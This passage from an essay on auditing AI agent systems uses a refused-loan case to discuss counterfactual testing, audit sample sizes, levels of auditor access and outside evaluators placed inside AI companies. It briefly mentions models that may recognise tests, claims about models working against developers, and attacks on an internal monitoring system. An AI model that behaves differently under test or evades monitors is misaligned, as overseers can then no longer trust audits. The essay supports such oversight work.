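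If an exact replay is impossible, a regulator can still learn from many approximate ones. Suppose the document agent labels the €800 as transfers in 190 of 200 runs. The fault is then systematic, and the supplier has to fix it. If the agent makes that error in only four runs, the applicant was unlucky. An exact replay could not distinguish these cases, because it would return the same label every time.

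### Changing one input

A stated reason implies what the decision would be if the facts were different. Suppose a lender says it refused a loan because repayments of €1,000 a month exceed 40% of the applicant's income. If that is true, the decision should change once monthly income reaches €2,500. The regulator can change the income in the file, rerun the agents and check whether the decision changes as expected. Because outputs vary between runs, it should run each version many times. The results below are invented.

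| Change to the file | Prediction | Result in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the summary raised to €2,400 | Refusal, at 42% of income | 99 refusals |
| Income in the summary raised to €2,600 | Approval, at 38% | 98 approvals |
| Income in the summary raised to €2,600, and a different home district | Approval, at 38% | 97 approvals |
| €500 a month in client payments added to the bank statements | Approval, at 38% | 91 refusals |

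The first three results suggest that the policy and decision agents apply the cap as the lender claims and that they ignore the district. The district test needs a file that would otherwise pass, because the low income figure in the original file would lead to a refusal in any district.

The last result shows that the fault lies with the document agent, which usually counted the new payments as transfers too, so the summary still gave an income of €2,100. A regulator who changed only the summary would have missed this error, because it occurs before the summary is written.

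Companies can also give applicants such comparisons as counterfactual explanations. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that these explanations do not reveal how a model reaches its decisions and that recipients have to take them on authority. She adds that whoever selects the comparison gains power over people who need a different outcome, because those people will probably do what it suggests. She is writing about governments, but a lender could also choose to mention an applicant's debts rather than their income.

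A regulator that chooses and runs its own comparisons avoids being steered this way. It still cannot use those comparisons to judge whether 40% is a fair cap, or whether it is acceptable for freelancers to suffer more errors than other applicants. Pamuk wants those responsible to justify such choices publicly, for the system as a whole.

The regulator should also keep its test files private. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

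### Checking a random sample

To find out whether other applicants have the same problem, the regulator can draw files at random and check every claim in them against the original documents. Suppose 2% of files contain a fault. The chance that a random file has none is 0.98, so the chance of finding at least one fault in n files is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3, so the regulator needs 149 files. Rarer faults require much larger samples. The last column assumes that each file takes half an hour, slightly longer than experts took to label each failed run for Who&When.

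| Share of files with a fault | Files needed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 |
| 5% | 59 | 30 |
| 2% | 149 | 75 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 |

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every fault. If she misses one in five, she needs 186 files instead of 149. Checking fewer claims per file doesn't reduce the total number of claims she has to check. If each file contains four claims and she checks one at random, she needs 598 files and therefore checks 598 claims, compared with 596 if she checks every claim in 149 files.

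A regulator can reduce the sample far more by knowing which files to draw it from. In the earlier example, the document agent misread 40% of the statements from applicants with irregular incomes, who made up 5% of all applicants. Those errors affect 2% of all files, so a random sample of all files would need 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one error, while a random sample of files from applicants with irregular incomes would need six.

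If 149 files contain no fault, the true rate is probably below 2%, though it may not be zero. The files should include approved loans as well as refusals, since an agent that overstates incomes would harm people by approving loans they cannot afford.

### What an inspector needs to see

These tests require different levels of access. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs, from white-box access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to information about its development. Grey-box access provides some internal information, such as token probabilities. For agent systems, access to traces is another level.

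| Access | What it includes | Use in the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Inputs and final outputs | Submit altered applications and compare the decisions |
| Traces | Messages, tool calls and their results | Find the €800 at the first handoff, and rerun agents separately |
| Internals | Parameters and intermediate values, and the ability to train the model further | Investigate why the model labelled the payments as transfers |
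| Development records | Training data, documentation and internal test results | Find out whether the supplier ever tested irregular incomes |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss rare failures. Auditors also cannot test the parts of a system separately. The regulator could use queries to discover that the lender refuses too many freelancers, but not which of the three agents was responsible.

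*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong for language models, which may recognise a test, as Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggests.

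The two positions are compatible because a minimum is not always sufficient. For the refused loan, traces would be enough to identify the error and correct the decision.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In January 2024, the voluntary outside audits of leading private models known to Casper and colleagues relied on queries and limited documentation. Access has since improved. For a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chains of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

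In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access need the company's approval to publish.

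OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are not getting the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing specific claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that the company could detect reasoning behind such behaviour. These claims could turn out to be false, so they can at least be inspected.

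Outside reviewers have already found faults in AI companies' risk reports and monitoring systems. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section on AI research in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. METR also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

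These evaluators examine model developers, not the businesses that use the models. If the document agent ran on one of Anthropic's models, METR's team could study how reliable that model's reasoning is in general, but the ban on customer data would presumably keep the team from reading the loan applicant's file. The financial supervisor would still have to test the lender's system.

### What financial supervisors could accept

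*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) discusses what to do when a supervisor finds that a model performs well but nobody can fully explain it. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own.

They suggest that a financial institution should first justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a range of scenarios. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, a supervisor could waive part of the usual requirement for an explanation. The gap in the explanation would have to be limited, and the supervisor would take account of how risky the use was. The institution would also need safeguards, such as:

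- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable, repeatable results, including tests by third parties
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- human oversight and better control of data
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to stop using it quickly if serious flaws appear

The paper suggests tighter limits on models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors could allow such models only for certain risks, or set a stricter minimum for the capital figure they produce.

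The lender's document agent might qualify for a waiver if it read untidy statements much better than conventional software did. The policy agent would not, because its task is simple arithmetic. Repeatability tests would not protect the applicant from a consistent error, such as always misclassifying client payments as transfers, so the supervisor would also need to compare the document agent's outputs with the statements.

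Models from outside suppliers are harder to supervise. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, American guidance accepts that banks that cannot see inside such a model may have to rely more on benchmarks and on testing how its output changes with its inputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and treats a supplier's model as unfit for use if the institution does not fully understand it. The paper also notes that existing guidelines do not make clear what counts as a change to an AI model. This matters for every test described here, because a supplier's update could make earlier results obsolete.

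### Cost, expertise and independence

Testing the lender would mostly take staff time. One person would need about two weeks to check 149 files, while running five versions of a file 100 times each would take little computing. Investigating a large system can take far more resources, as in the Hugging Face case.

Supervisors also need staff who understand what companies submit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call training them "no trivial task". In a British survey they cite, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. The tests on the refused loan require less expertise, since a loan officer can compare a summary with bank statements. Studying a model's internals requires specialists, and regulators that hire them from industry may come to depend on a small group of experts. Pamuk fears that such experts would gain more power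 from transparency than the public would.

Six people may also be too few to inspect a large AI developer. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

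Confidentiality is a real constraint, but it rarely justifies refusing all access. Casper and colleagues describe a way for auditors to run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its parameters. Companies can also let auditors work in secure rooms or bind them by contract. Cases are harder when a trade secret is itself evidence of risk. Outsiders would need architectural details to settle a dispute like the one over GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes such details. Withholding chains of thought causes a similar problem. Davies and Bearman point out that nobody outside the company can then reproduce its published scores for faithfulness or monitorability.

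The most serious objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they inspect. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangements are voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

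Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Under the November agreement, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

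A regulator with legal powers can avoid some of this dependence by paying its own staff, choosing its own test files and publishing without the lender's permission. To keep the lender from leaving out awkward cases, the regulator could draw its sample from the credit register's list of queries, which the lender cannot edit. It would still need the document agent's supplier to keep the old model available. Without that model, the regulator could check the €2,100 against the statements but could not rerun the step that produced it.
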